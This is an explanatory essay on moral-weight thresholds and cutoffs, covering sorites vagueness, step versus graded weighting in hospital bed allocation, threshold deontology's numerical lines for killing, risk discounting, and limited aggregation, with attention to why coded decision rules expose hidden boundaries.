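# Thresholds in the moral weight of lives, and why an AI decision-maker cannot easily be given a sharp cutoff

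## What is a threshold of moral weight, and why can a tiny change flip a decision?

The moral weight of a person is how much that person's life or claim counts compared with others in a decision. Under many moral views and practical rules, this weight, or the decision based on it, changes at some point along a scale, such as a number of lives, a chance of survival or a stage of development. That point is called a threshold, or cutoff. Hardly anyone can say exactly where thresholds lie. This interests philosophers, and it is a problem for engineers because a computer program needs an exact value to apply one.

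A hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who will both die without it. A model estimates that the first patient has a 50% chance of surviving with the bed and the second has a 49% chance. The patients are otherwise alike, and the hospital awards the bed on these two numbers alone, but it still has to decide how a chance of survival turns into moral weight. It could use a graded rule, under which weight changes gradually with circumstances, so a patient with a slightly better chance counts for slightly more. Or it could give full priority to everyone at or above 50% and none to anyone below. With these estimates, both rules give the bed to the first patient.

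### Vague words and the heap

Suppose the hospital had written its rule in words instead, telling doctors to admit patients with "a reasonable chance" of survival. That phrase is vague because it has no apparent exact boundary and has borderline cases, in which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, contrasts the sentence "Mary has 11 siblings" with "Mary has many siblings". Counting the siblings settles whether the first is true but can leave the second open, since "many" doesn't refer to a particular number.

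The standard example of a vague word is "heap". One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, then two do not, and if two do not, then three do not. Enough of these steps lead to the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. An argument that moves from a clear case to an absurd conclusion by steps too small to matter is called a sorites argument, after *soros*, the Greek for heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC, and lists what any such argument needs: a series of values in order, neighbours so alike that the word seems to fit both or neither, and a word that is true of the first value and false of the last. A word is called tolerant if very small differences do not affect whether it applies. The argument also works in reverse. If grains are taken from a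 million one at a time, the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that a single grain is still a heap.

The hospital's phrase has the same problem. A patient with a 90% chance of survival has a reasonable chance, and lowering a reasonable chance by a tenth of a percentage point cannot make it unreasonable. But repeating that step 900 times leads to the conclusion that a patient with no chance of survival has a reasonable chance.

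Another version of the argument is more awkward for anyone who has to write rules. If 90% is reasonable and 0% is not, then lowering the figure a tenth of a point at a time must lead to a last reasonable value, with the next value down being unreasonable. So people who use the word "reasonable" competently apparently have to draw a line, even though tolerance implies that they must not. Philosophers disagree about whether such a line exists but is hidden.

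The same kind of argument can be made with moral words. Constantinescu, in *Moral Vagueness*, borrows a case from the philosopher Roy Sorensen. If it is wrong to draw 5,000 millilitres of blood from someone for a blood test, and drawing one millilitre less can never make it right, then repeating that step implies that it is wrong to draw even a single millilitre. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, imagines a single-celled embryo growing in an incubator until it is a three-year-old child. It is somewhat plausible that one may kill the single cell rather than a cat, and that one more millisecond of growth could never change this. Repeating that step for every millisecond leads to the conclusion that one may kill the child to spare the cat.

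Being vague is different from being a matter of degree. Constantinescu points out that "tall" and "between 100 and 200 cm high" both concern height, which comes in exact degrees, yet only "tall" is vague. Likewise, a chance of survival can be an exact number, while "a reasonable chance" is vague. A graded rule that sets weight equal to the chance of survival is exact. A cutoff at 50% is also exact, but it raises the question of why the line should be at 50% and not 49%. Choosing an exact number also doesn't make the original word any less vague. Constantinescu's example is the legal age of 18 for watching pornography. Nobody thinks that pornography harms a viewer one second before he turns 18 and stops harming him one second after.

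### A choice flip and a jump in weight

Let x and y be the two patients' chances of survival with the bed, written as fractions, and let w be the function that turns a chance into moral weight. The hospital's rule is then:

give the bed to the first patient if w(x) > w(y), and to the second if w(y) > w(x).

The simplest graded rule sets weight equal to chance:

w(x) = x.

With x = 0.50 and y = 0.49, the first patient gets the bed. If that patient's condition worsens slightly, so that x = 0.48, the second patient gets it. Any such change in which option wins is a choice flip, whether or not any weight has jumped. No weight jumped here, because the first patient's weight fell gradually with the chance, from 0.50 to 0.48.

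Any rule that picks the highest score will produce choice flips, because a single bed cannot be divided in proportion to the scores. These flips have little effect on the number of lives saved, because they happen where the options are almost equal. If the hospital gave the bed to a patient at 48% when the other was at 49%, it would lose 0.01 of an expected life, or one life in every hundred such decisions. In general, the loss from picking the wrong patient is the difference between x and y, which shrinks to zero at the point where the choice flips. The hospital's choice of patient changes abruptly there, but the number of lives it can expect to save, which is the larger of x and y, changes only gradually.

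Now put a cutoff into the weights themselves:

w(x) = 1 if x ≥ 0.50, and w(x) = 0 if x < 0.50.

With patients at 50% and 49%, the first has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. A small change in circumstances brings a large change in moral weight, a jump that mathematicians call a discontinuity. The first patient gets the bed under both this rule and the graded rule, but the graded rule gives the second patient nearly as much weight as the first. The difference between the two rules is clearer with other pairs of patients.

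| Chances of survival (first, second) | Weights under w(x) = x | Who gets the bed | Weights with a step at 50% | Who gets the bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 49% | 0.50, 0.49 | First | 1, 0 | First |
| 48%, 49% | 0.48, 0.49 | Second | 0, 0 | Neither has priority |
| 51%, 95% | 0.51, 0.95 | Second | 1, 1 | Tie |

In the last row, a patient with a 95% chance ties with one who barely qualifies. If the hospital breaks the tie by tossing a coin, it saves 0.22 fewer lives on average than if it chose the first patient.

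The loss grows when groups of different sizes compete. Suppose an emergency team can reach either ten patients who would each have a 49% chance of survival if treated, or one patient who would have a 50% chance, and the hospital adds up the weights on each side. Under the linear rule, the ten have a total weight of 4.9 and the single patient has 0.5. Under the step, the ten have a total weight of 0 and the single patient has 1, so the team goes to the single patient, and the expected number of survivors is 4.4 lower. The team would make the same choice if there were a thousand patients at 49%. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, examines a view about pain with the same structure, on which a slight difference in intensity can outweigh any difference in duration. Pummer finds that this view involves an implausible "fanaticism about slight differences in intensity".

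Only the jump in weight needs a moral justification. Someone who accepts that chances of survival should count in proportion doesn't need to justify separately where the choice flips, because the two patients' chances and the shortage of beds determine that. One can reasonably ask whether chances of survival should count at all, but that question is about the whole line w(x) = x, not a particular point on it. A defender of the step has to explain what changes at 50% that could make two patients whose chances are one percentage point apart differ in moral weight as much as any two patients can.

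Both rules are still all or nothing for the patient who loses. A patient with a 48% chance dies because another had a 49% chance, and some philosophers would rather hold a lottery between patients who are so nearly equal. Their objection is to how the bed is allocated, and it applies even if everyone agrees on the weights.

A tiny change can flip a verdict of right or wrong as well as a choice. In *Continuity in Morality and Law*, Segev considers standard consequentialism, which says that one must always do whatever has the best consequences. If giving $1,000 a month to charity would have the best results overall, then giving $990 is wrong, and so is giving nothing. An act that scores 98% fails if the best act scores 100%. The verdict is all-or-nothing, even though every consideration behind it may be continuous. Segev thinks the problem lies in the verdict, so he defends scalar consequentialism,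 a minority view that ranks acts from best to worst, with the distances between them, but doesn't label any of them "wrong". Its critics answer that a moral theory must tell people what to do, and that some acts, such as torturing people for fun, are plainly wrong. The bed goes to the patient at 50% on either view, because even a scalar ranking shows which act there is most reason to do. But the scalar view rejects the idea that a doctor who chose the patient at 49% did something gravely wrong. Dougherty makes a related observation about the embryo: if the difference between permissible and impermissible killing can depend on the smallest step in development, people may come to attach less importance to that difference.

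A hospital could also defend a cutoff on practical grounds, because tired staff can apply it quickly and it is hard to manipulate. Segev discusses similar simplifications in the law. He argues that the reasons for and against them are basically the same, such as preventing undeserved suffering, and that the balance depends on facts about each rule's effects that nobody has fully gathered. Practical grounds can be a good reason to use a cutoff, but they are not evidence that the patient at 49% has no moral weight, and a hospital that relied on them would have to move the line whenever another position worked better.

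Smoothing out the step is no cure if the curve stays steep. Consider the function

w(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−100(x − 0.5))).

This graded rule has no step, but weight rises from 0.27 at a 49% chance to 0.73 at 51%. That rise is steep enough to raise the same question as a jump. A graded rule avoids the question only if weight changes gradually.

A cutoff, however, does not have to mark a jump in moral weight. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to prescribe a preventive drug, and failing to treat someone who later falls ill is nine times as bad as treating someone who would have stayed well. The two expected harms balance when the risk of illness is 10%, because 0.10 × 9 = 0.90 × 1. The doctor therefore treats patients above that risk and does not treat patients below it. The decision flips at 10%, but both options are equally good there, and a patient at 9% or 11% loses little if the doctor chooses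 the other one. So a number in a rule does not show which kind of threshold it is, because that depends on how much someone just on the wrong side of it stands to lose.

### When the estimate is wrong

The chances in these examples come from a model, and models make errors. Riley and colleagues, in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, observe that most models in medicine give a single figure for a patient's risk without stating how uncertain it is. A doctor who sees "49%" usually cannot tell whether the plausible range is 48% to 50% or 35% to 63%.

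Suppose that a patient's true chance of survival is 52%, and that the model's estimates scatter around the truth in a normal distribution with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The estimate falls below a cutoff of 50% whenever the error is worse than minus 2 points, which is 0.4 standard errors. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard errors, the probability is

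Φ((50 − 52) / 5) = Φ(−0.4) ≈ 0.34.

So about one time in three, a patient who meets the criterion gets no priority. If nobody else qualifies and the bed stays empty, the expected loss is 0.52 of a life. A patient with a true chance of 60% has only about a 2% probability of falling below the cutoff, so patients close to it bear nearly all the risk of a mistake.

Under the linear rule, an error of 5 points changes a patient's weight by only 0.05, but it will often still flip the choice. If two patients have true chances of 52% and 51%, with independent errors of the same size, the estimates put them in the wrong order about 44% of the time, and each mistake loses 0.01 of an expected life. If their true chances are 60% and 50%, the order is wrong in only about 8% of cases, but each mistake loses 0.10 of an expected life.

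Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, describes the same contrast in the law. He calls the relation between an input and an output smooth when a gradual change in the input changes the output gradually, and bumpy when a gradual change sometimes affects the output dramatically and sometimes has no effect. Drawing a line slightly in the wrong place causes only a small error when the relation is smooth, but when it is bumpy, as he thinks it often is in criminal law, the same mistake can keep someone in prison for decades longer than necessary.

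Uncertainty therefore matters most for people whose range of plausible values contains the cutoff. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, a paper on how much data a prediction model needs, gives an example from heart disease. Doctors typically consider statins, which lower cholesterol, once a patient's ten-year risk reaches 10%. An interval from 30% to 95% is very wide but may be acceptable, because every value in it is above 10% and would lead to the same prescription. A narrower interval, from 5% to 30%, may be unacceptable because it includes values on both sides of the cutoff.

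Some of the damage is avoidable, because researchers often split a continuous measurement into "high" and "low" long before anyone has to make a decision. The statistical recommendations in *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions* point out that people just below a cut-point are rarely if ever completely different from people just above it. They cite trials of exercise in pregnancy in which splitting body mass index in two lost as much information as discarding about a third of the data. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* accepts that categories are needed for decisions, but not for analysis. For the hospital, this means keeping the estimate and its error until the last step before converting them into a yes or no.

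Errors in the estimate also make a sharp cutoff look gradual when averaged over many patients. With a cutoff at 50% and a standard error of 5 points, the share of patients who receive priority rises smoothly with their true chance: about 34% of those at 48%, half of those at 50%, and about 66% of those at 52%. The mathematician Émile Borel proposed this kind of S-shaped curve for vague words in 1907, in place of a step. In Égré's illustration, the threshold for "tall" varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so a man of 182 cm counts as tall with a probability of about 66%. In the hospital, however, each patient still gets full priority or none, and near the cutoff the result depends on luck, so a noisy cutoff is a poor substitute for a graded rule.

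### Why a program brings the boundary into the open

People can work with a vague rule because they can leave its boundary unstated. A doctor who looks for "a reasonable chance" can settle the clear cases and talk the others over with a colleague without ever naming a number. In many American states, jurors decide whether a reckless killing was murder or manslaughter by asking whether it showed "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Kolber complains that nobody tells them where on the scale of recklessness "extreme" begins, or what sentence follows from either verdict. He compares their task to marking where "tall" begins in a line of a hundred women without knowing whether the point is to reach a shelf or to play professional basketball. Some people would mark off the tallest 10%, others the tallest 40%. Such disagreements stay hidden as long as each jury decides a single case.

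In the "forced march" version of the sorites, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a speaker must classify every pile in the series, grain by grain. Borel thought that questions about whether a word like "heap" applies were "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer", and a person in conversation can decline to give one. A program that awards a bed is closer to the speaker in the forced march, because it returns an output for every input it accepts. Anyone can run it on every chance of survival from 0% to 100% in steps of a tenth of a point. Unless the program draws at random, the 1,001 outputs will show exactly where the answer changes, whether or not anybody meant the line to fall there.

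When a rule doesn't specify what happens at the boundary, the outcome depends on details of the code, which need not reflect a view about whose life matters more. If the programmer writes "above 50%" when "50% or above" would have been just as acceptable, a patient at exactly 50% loses priority. When two patients tie, a program that sorts the list and takes the top entry may give the bed to whoever's record came first. A missing estimate can be worse. In many programming languages, comparing an undefined number with the cutoff returns false, so a patient without an estimate is grouped with those below it.

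A program can have a cutoff even if nobody wrote one into it. Égré explains that a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, computes a score for each category, converts the scores into probabilities and usually assigns the most probable category. With only two categories, this means a cutoff at 50%. He adds that the right cutoff depends partly on utility, or how good or bad the possible outcomes are. A 50% cutoff is right only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. For the preventive drug, where one mistake was nine times as bad as the other, a 50% cutoff would withhold treatment from everyone with a risk between 10% and 50%. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing such models, advises researchers to choose the threshold with clinical experts and patients before assessing a model's usefulness, and warns that one threshold is unlikely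 to suit every setting and every person.

The programmer can add a third output, such as "refer to a doctor", for borderline cases. The program then needs two boundaries instead of one, and they are no easier to place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness says that it is normally unclear where the unclarity begins. It gives the example of twilight, which lies between day and night, though people are just as unsure when twilight starts. If the hospital refers everyone between 45% and 55%, a patient at 45% gets a doctor's judgement and a patient at 44.9% gets an automatic refusal.

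## How many lives justify breaking a rule against killing?

A surgeon has five patients who will each die without a transplant, and a healthy sixth patient whose organs would save all five. Most people think the surgeon must not kill the sixth patient, even to save the other five. The usual explanation is that killing violates a constraint, which is a moral rule that forbids an act even when breaking the rule would do somewhat more good. Moral weight does not explain the judgment, because the sixth patient's life counts for no more than any of the others.

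In *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, Johnson (2019) compares the surgeon case with another. Nuclear devices are about to kill everyone between Washington and Boston, and the only way to stop them is to reach a detonator inside an innocent bystander, which will kill the bystander. Many people who would stop the surgeon think it right to kill the bystander. If they are right about both cases, killing one person to save others must become right somewhere between five lives and several million.

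### Three positions

Suppose someone can save N people by killing one innocent person. Absolutists hold that the killing is wrong however large N is. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) cites as the classic statement of this position. Consequentialists recognise no constraint against killing, so they hold that the killing is right, other things being equal, if N is at least 2.

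Threshold deontology lies between these positions. Deontology is the family of theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Threshold deontologists accept such constraints but think that they give way once enough is at stake. If T is the threshold, their rule is:

killing one person to save N is wrong if N < T, and permissible, or required, if N ≥ T.

The other two positions fit the same rule, with T = 2 for consequentialists and no finite T for absolutists. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave fifty lives as an example of a threshold for killing, and the encyclopedia entry gives a thousand for torture.

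The rule does not settle how moral weight changes at the threshold, T. The constraint could simply be a heavy weight against killing. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as much as the deaths of 1,000 others. If killing one person would save N others, the balance in favour of killing is N − 1,000, which is −1 when N is 999 and 0 when N is 1,000. The choice changes at 1,000 even though the weight does not jump there.

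A constraint could also work as a switch, so that the number of people in danger doesn't affect the verdict until it reaches T, and from then on only outcomes matter. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook 2017) discusses a fitting comparison by the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who likens a constraint to a dam, behind which the water can rise a long way without spilling over. With a switch at 1,000, the thousandth person in danger causes a jump in weight, raising the number of lives that count in favour of killing from 0 to 1,000.

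The difference matters when more than one person would have to die. Suppose 1,000 people are in danger and saving them requires two killings. If each killing weighs as much as 1,000 deaths, the act is wrong, because 2,000 lives would have to be at stake. If only outcomes matter once the threshold T is reached, the act is right, and it would still be right if it required 999 killings. The encyclopedia entry lists how to reason past the threshold among the theory's unsolved problems.

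### Alexander's objection

Moore declared himself a threshold deontologist in 1989. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander attacked the whole idea in his reply, *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000).

Suppose a rule permits killing one person only if doing so saves at least 1,000 others. A bomb is about to kill 999 people in a building, and killing a bystander would stop it. Under the rule, this is wrong. Then one more person walks into the building, and killing the bystander becomes permissible, or even a duty. The bystander has done nothing, and the other 999 are in as much danger as before. Their deaths would already have been a catastrophe, and the thousandth death would be no worse than any of the others. So it is hard to see why one more person should change whether the bystander may be killed, or why the line should be at 1,000 and not at 900 or 2,000.

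Alexander builds several cases on this, which Cook quotes and tries to answer. In these cases, torturing an innocent person is permissible only if at least 100 lives are at stake. In one, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb, and the police can make him talk only by torturing his innocent mother. They begin, and he tells them where one hostage is. Only 99 are still in danger, so the police apparently have to stop, having tortured someone to save a single life, which the rule was supposed to forbid. Cook answers that the torture is justified by the total number of people it will save, so the police may continue until all 100 are safe. But he accepts that if the terrorist was going to stop talking after 50 hostages, the torture was wrong from the start. The police cannot know when they begin how many hostages he will reveal, so they need a rule for acting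 on a forecast.

In another case there are only 99 hostages. A man in a wheelchair is near enough to the bomb to risk injury but not death. The police lure him closer, which brings the number of endangered lives to 100, and torture the mother. The terrorist gives in and everyone survives, including the man, who may be better off than if the police had left him alone. Cook replies that luring the man was wrong because the police used him as a means to torturing the mother. This reply rules out the trick, but it would not help the mother if the man had wheeled himself into the area by accident, since the count would then reach 100 without anyone doing wrong.

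The idea that the last person decides everything is partly an illusion. If any one of the 1,000 people in the building had stayed at home, the number would have been 999, so the latecomer has no more influence than the rest. Cook similarly points out that only the water at the top of the dam spills over, but no hostage is above the others. This still leaves open how much a difference of one person should matter. It matters very little if the constraint works like a heavy weight, because the balance changes by one life. But if the constraint works like a switch, one person makes the difference between a grave wrong and a possible duty, and Alexander's complaint applies in full.

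Alexander also objects that people who were not resources for others suddenly become resources when the number of lives at stake reaches T. Johnson answers that the constraint still applies beyond T, although breaking it is permissible. She compares a rich woman who saves 10,000 people with a donation and a man who saves 10,001 by killing one. The woman can be proud and happy, but something would be wrong with the man if he felt the same. He should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic remorse, which combines guilt and anguish with the knowledge that the act was necessary. Johnson takes this as a sign that he still owes respect to the person he killed. This is a good answer to the objection about resources, and it fits a constraint that can be outweighed better than one that disappears at T. However, it is as compatible with a threshold of 50 as with one of 5,000.

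### Is any number better than another?

A person may not know where T lies, or there may be no reason for it to lie in one place rather than another. Ellis (1992) discusses the second problem in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*. He imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless someone commits a murder. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400, which saves everyone on a hijacked plane. Threshold deontologists think that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, so there seems to be a number at which the murder becomes right. Nothing seems to justify any particular number, yet the difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary. Ellis argues that these claims are inconsistent and that threshold deontologists have no good way of giving any of them up.

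Defenders of a threshold could say that its value, T, is a fact nobody has discovered. Ellis compares this with the belief that a foetus becomes a person at some precise but unknown moment. He thinks that belief is false, but it makes sense, because there could be undiscovered facts about persons. In the series of murders, everyone already knows how many people each act would kill and save, and it is hard to imagine what further discovery could show that Act 27 was the first right one. This reply explains why people cannot name T, but not why T has the value it does. Spreading one's credence over many values of T is a way to deal with not knowing T, but it also doesn't explain what would make one of those values correct.

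According to Ellis, the most popular reply is that T is vague, like the boundary of a heap. He grants that the change could be gradual, since there could be cases between saving 56 people and saving 57, such as saving 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel. Vagueness excuses people from stating T exactly, but they still need a reason for the range they choose. Although red turns into orange gradually, speakers agree about which shades are clearly red, so nobody could put the change just anywhere in the spectrum. Ellis asks why murder would become right at roughly 50 to 60 lives rather than 7 to 20.

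In Cook's account, killing and refusing to kill are both permissible in a middle range of cases. This range might run from 50 to 100 lives at stake, with killing forbidden below it and required above it. No single extra life then turns a forbidden act into a duty, but the range has two boundaries, and each needs its own justification.

Cook would find the thresholds by asking people. He argues that threshold deontology is meant to capture common-sense morality, so a community's considered judgements, or some average of them, determine its thresholds, which may differ between cultures. Unlike the appeal to vagueness, this gives a reason for choosing one number over another, though it is less clear whether the reason is a moral one. Ellis points out that people must be able to criticise the morality of their own group. If everyone agreed on a threshold of 50 and nobody could say why, he writes,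 that would be "an utterly bizarre mystery" and not a discovery about right and wrong. Cook replies that people can revise their judgements, and that a theory of common-sense morality doesn't need a deeper explanation of the judgements it is based on.

Averaging people's thresholds also requires choosing which average to use and whose answers to include. Suppose five people put the threshold at 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 lives. Their mean is 2,232 and their median is 100. If a sixth person says "never", the mean has no finite value. Cook leaves out absolutists and strict consequentialists on the grounds that their intuitions are contrary to common sense, so somebody has to decide who counts as having common sense before the survey begins.

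Defenders can also point out that every view that permits trade-offs has a point where the verdict changes. For consequentialists, it is N = 2. This is a fair answer to the complaint that one life changes the verdict, but consequentialists can explain why the change comes there, because two deaths are worse than one. Ellis gives a similar example from traffic law. A driver who speeds along an empty road to get a heart patient to hospital breaks a rule meant to protect life and limb, but does so for that same purpose, so people know roughly how to weigh the breach against the benefit. Deontologists think that murder is wrong in itself and not because of its results. Ellis concludes that there is no common unit for comparing that wrongness with a number of deaths.

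In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Moore (2018) answers Alexander by asking how deontologists should think about conflicting obligations in general. If the more stringent obligation prevails, a threshold is already part of the theory, as the point at which the obligation to save people becomes more stringent than the obligation not to kill. This explains why there is a threshold, but not why it should be 1,000 people rather than 500.

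The threshold can also vary with the harm done. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, stepping on a snail is easier to justify than stepping on a baby. The simplest form is a ratio k:

breaking the constraint is permissible if harm prevented ≥ k × harm done.

Nagel's fifty lives would make k = 50 for killing. A ratio helps with another of Alexander's cases, in which the police torture both the brother and the sister of a terrorist to save 100 hostages. With a fixed threshold of 100, it is unclear how the second victim counts. If the police must save 100 lives for each victim, torturing both would require saving 200 and is therefore wrong, although the ratio doesn't show which sibling they had no right to torture. The choice of 100 to 1 also needs a justification, just as the fixed threshold of 100 did. According to the encyclopedia entry, the sliding scale may also give exactly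 the same verdicts as a consequentialism that puts extra weight on what the agent does.

Some philosophers would explain the threshold by saying that there are several independent values. Saul Smilansky thinks threshold deontologists are really pluralists, who care about both constraints and consequences and let each prevail in some cases. Cook rejects the label because he thinks constraints are far weightier than consequences. Either way, having several values explains why both considerations matter, and so why there might be a threshold, but not where it is. Finding it is harder if the values have no common measure.

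Ellis proposes accepting some arbitrariness and modelling this part of morality on the law. Legislators who wanted to permit some killings of this kind would work out from the aims of the law roughly where the line should fall, then choose a point within that range. They would need to justify the range but not the exact point. This proposal gives up the view that killing is wrong simply in itself, which deontologists wanted to preserve. Still, both Ellis's method and Cook's survey would produce a number that a programmer could use.

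### A 10% chance of killing

So far the agent has known who will die. In practice people choose between chances, and a threshold stated in deaths does not say what to do about those. If killing one person counts as much as 1,000 deaths, a natural extension is to multiply that weight by the probability p of killing:

the act is permissible if N ≥ pT.

If the threshold T is 1,000 lives and falls in proportion to the probability of killing, an act that has a 10% chance of killing a bystander must save at least 100 people to be permissible. If the constraint instead applies in full to any act that might kill, the act must save at least 1,000. On a third view, the constraint applies in full only above a certain probability, such as 1%, and not at all below it.

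| Chance of killing the bystander | Lives needed if T shrinks with the chance | Lives needed if T is fixed | Lives needed if T is fixed but chances below 1% are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.9% | 9 | 1,000 | No constraint |
| One in a million | 0.001 | 1,000 | No constraint |

The fixed threshold does not work as a guide to ordinary life. *Duty and Doubt*, an essay on moral decisions under uncertainty, gives the example of people who drive to the shops for chocolate, which imposes a small risk of serious harm on everyone they pass. The fixed threshold would forbid these trips because they do not save 1,000 lives. If T instead shrinks in proportion to the chance of killing someone, a trip with a one in 100 million chance needs a benefit worth only a hundred-thousandth of a life. Chocolate can provide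 that benefit only if small pleasures can add up to part of a life, which is a separate dispute.

The benefit may be uncertain as well. Suppose the police in the hostage case think there is a 90% chance that the terrorist will reveal all 100 locations and a 10% chance that he will reveal none. The expected number of people saved is 90, below the threshold of 100, but there is a 90% chance that the torture would save 100 people and so meet Cook's condition. A usable rule has to specify whether T refers to expected lives saved or lives actually saved.

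Absolutists have a harder problem, because if killing is infinitely bad, then a one in a billion chance of killing is infinitely bad too, since any positive fraction of infinity is infinite. Lexical priority, under which lesser considerations only break ties in the first one, leads to a similar result. Michael Huemer's post *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* gives the example of John Rawls's theory of justice, under which a state may not take a penny from the poorest class even to produce a trillion dollars for the middle class. When the first consideration is the chance of killing someone, exact ties almost never occur, so a difference of one in a billion overrides every other reason.

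An absolutist who applies the constraint only when death is certain will hardly ever apply it, because hardly any act is certain to kill. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns that priorities of this kind are in danger of becoming irrelevant to decisions. The remaining option is to draw the line at some probability of death between zero and certainty.

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, defends lexical priorities with tools from decision theory. He gives each option separate scores for separate kinds of value. With a single score, a 10% and a 90% chance of an infinitely bad outcome come out equally bad, but with separate scores the agent compares 0.1 with 0.9 and takes the smaller risk. He also allows agents to ignore small enough risks, so that a tiny risk doesn't rule out driving to the shops. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision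 theory*, calls this strategy "discounting" and lists many other philosophers who have used it to make absolutist theories workable.

Discounting gives the absolutist a second cutoff, this time in probability, which raises the same question as T. If the line is at 1%, the rule doesn't constrain an act with a 0.9% chance of killing, but it forbids an act with a 1.1% chance whatever that act would achieve. Small risks also add up. A thousand acts that each have a 0.5% chance of killing a different person all fall below the line, but together they will kill five people on average, and the chance that nobody dies is less than 1%. This matters especially for a program that makes the same decision thousands of times. The programmer could apply the test to the whole series, but three such acts already carry a combined risk of about 1.5%, so the verdict would depend on how many decisions the programmer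 treated as one.

An absolutist can avoid a sharp cutoff in probability. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, by Seth Lazar and Lee-Stronach, defends absolutism with orthodox expected utility theory, which multiplies each outcome's finite value by its probability. With finite values, a ban on acts that are certain to kill can be absolute only if the value of saving more and more people levels off below the badness of one killing. Suppose that killing scores −1,000, and that the value of saving N people rises towards 900 without ever reaching it. No number of lives then justifies an act that is certain to kill. A 10% chance of killing scores −100, so enough lives can outweigh it, and the number needed rises gradually with the risk. The drawback is that each additional life counts for less. Once a great many people are safe, saving another thousand adds almost nothing, which few absolutists would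 want to say.

Uncertainty about who will die raises a different problem. The blog post *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) summarises a case by the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk. A train is about to kill two people, and pushing a third person off a bridge would stop it. Deontologists normally say that the push is wrong. But if all three people are in closed suitcases and nobody knows who is where, the push lowers each person's chance of dying from two in three to one in three, so all of them have reason to want it.

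A threshold deontologist faces a larger version of this just below the threshold. If T = 1,000 and there is one person in a suitcase on the bridge and 999 on the track, refusing to push gives each of the 1,000 people a 99.9% chance of dying, while pushing gives each a 0.1% chance. Bentham's Bulldog thinks deontologists have no plausible reply. They could say that the push wrongs nobody, since everyone would agree to it in advance. But if someone opens the suitcase, the person inside no longer has any reason to agree and the push becomes wrong again, so anyone who wanted to save the other 999 would have to leave it closed.

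## Can enough smaller harms outweigh a life?

Thresholds also appear in choices about whom to help, even when nobody has to kill. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person from death or a larger group from paralysis. Many people think the rescuer should prevent the paralysis if the group is large enough. But if the larger group faces only mild headaches, many of the same people think the rescuer should save the life, no matter how large the group is.

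In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) uses these two cases to separate three positions. Under pure aggregation, we add up different people's claims and help the side with the larger total, so enough headaches outweigh a death. Under anti-aggregation, we always satisfy the strongest single claim, even if a billion people become paralysed. Limited aggregation is meant to keep the judgements about both cases by letting smaller claims add up against a larger one only if they are serious enough to be relevant to it.

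Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, quotes an example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. During a World Cup match, equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Nobody can free him without switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if he waits. If 100 million people are watching, rescuing him at once means they will miss a combined 1.5 billion minutes of football, or about 2,850 years. Supporters of limited aggregation think the station should still rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

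### The relevance rule

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve turned this idea into a rule, which Tomlin sets out in five steps:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Two claims compete if the rescuer cannot satisfy both.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is sufficiently strong compared with the strongest competing claim.
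5. The rescuer should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, each counted according to its strength.

Step 4 removes the viewers' claims from the calculation because missing fifteen minutes of football is trivial next to an hour of electric shocks. Only Jones's claim is left, so he wins at step 5. A claim to avoid paralysis is strong enough to be relevant to a claim to avoid death, so in that case the number of people on each side matters.

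The threshold lies in the words "sufficiently strong", which are as vague as "a reasonable chance". It also creates a jump in weight, because a claim that barely passes counts at its full strength, while slightly weaker claims count for nothing, even if there are a million of them.

### From one death to a million headaches

Suppose that ten people facing a slightly lesser harm always outweigh one person facing a greater harm. Then ten people facing complete paralysis outweigh one death. A hundred people about to lose both legs outweigh those ten, a thousand about to lose a hand outweigh the hundred, and ten thousand about to lose a finger outweigh the thousand. Two more steps, to a hundred thousand broken fingers and then a million mild headaches, imply that the headaches outweigh the death. Anyone who thinks these drops are too large can add more harms in between. Twelve steps at the same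 ratio would require a trillion headaches, which is still a finite number.

Philosophers call this a spectrum argument. Besides the ratio, it assumes that the ratio holds for larger groups, so that if ten outweigh one, a hundred outweigh ten. It also assumes transitivity, which means that if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

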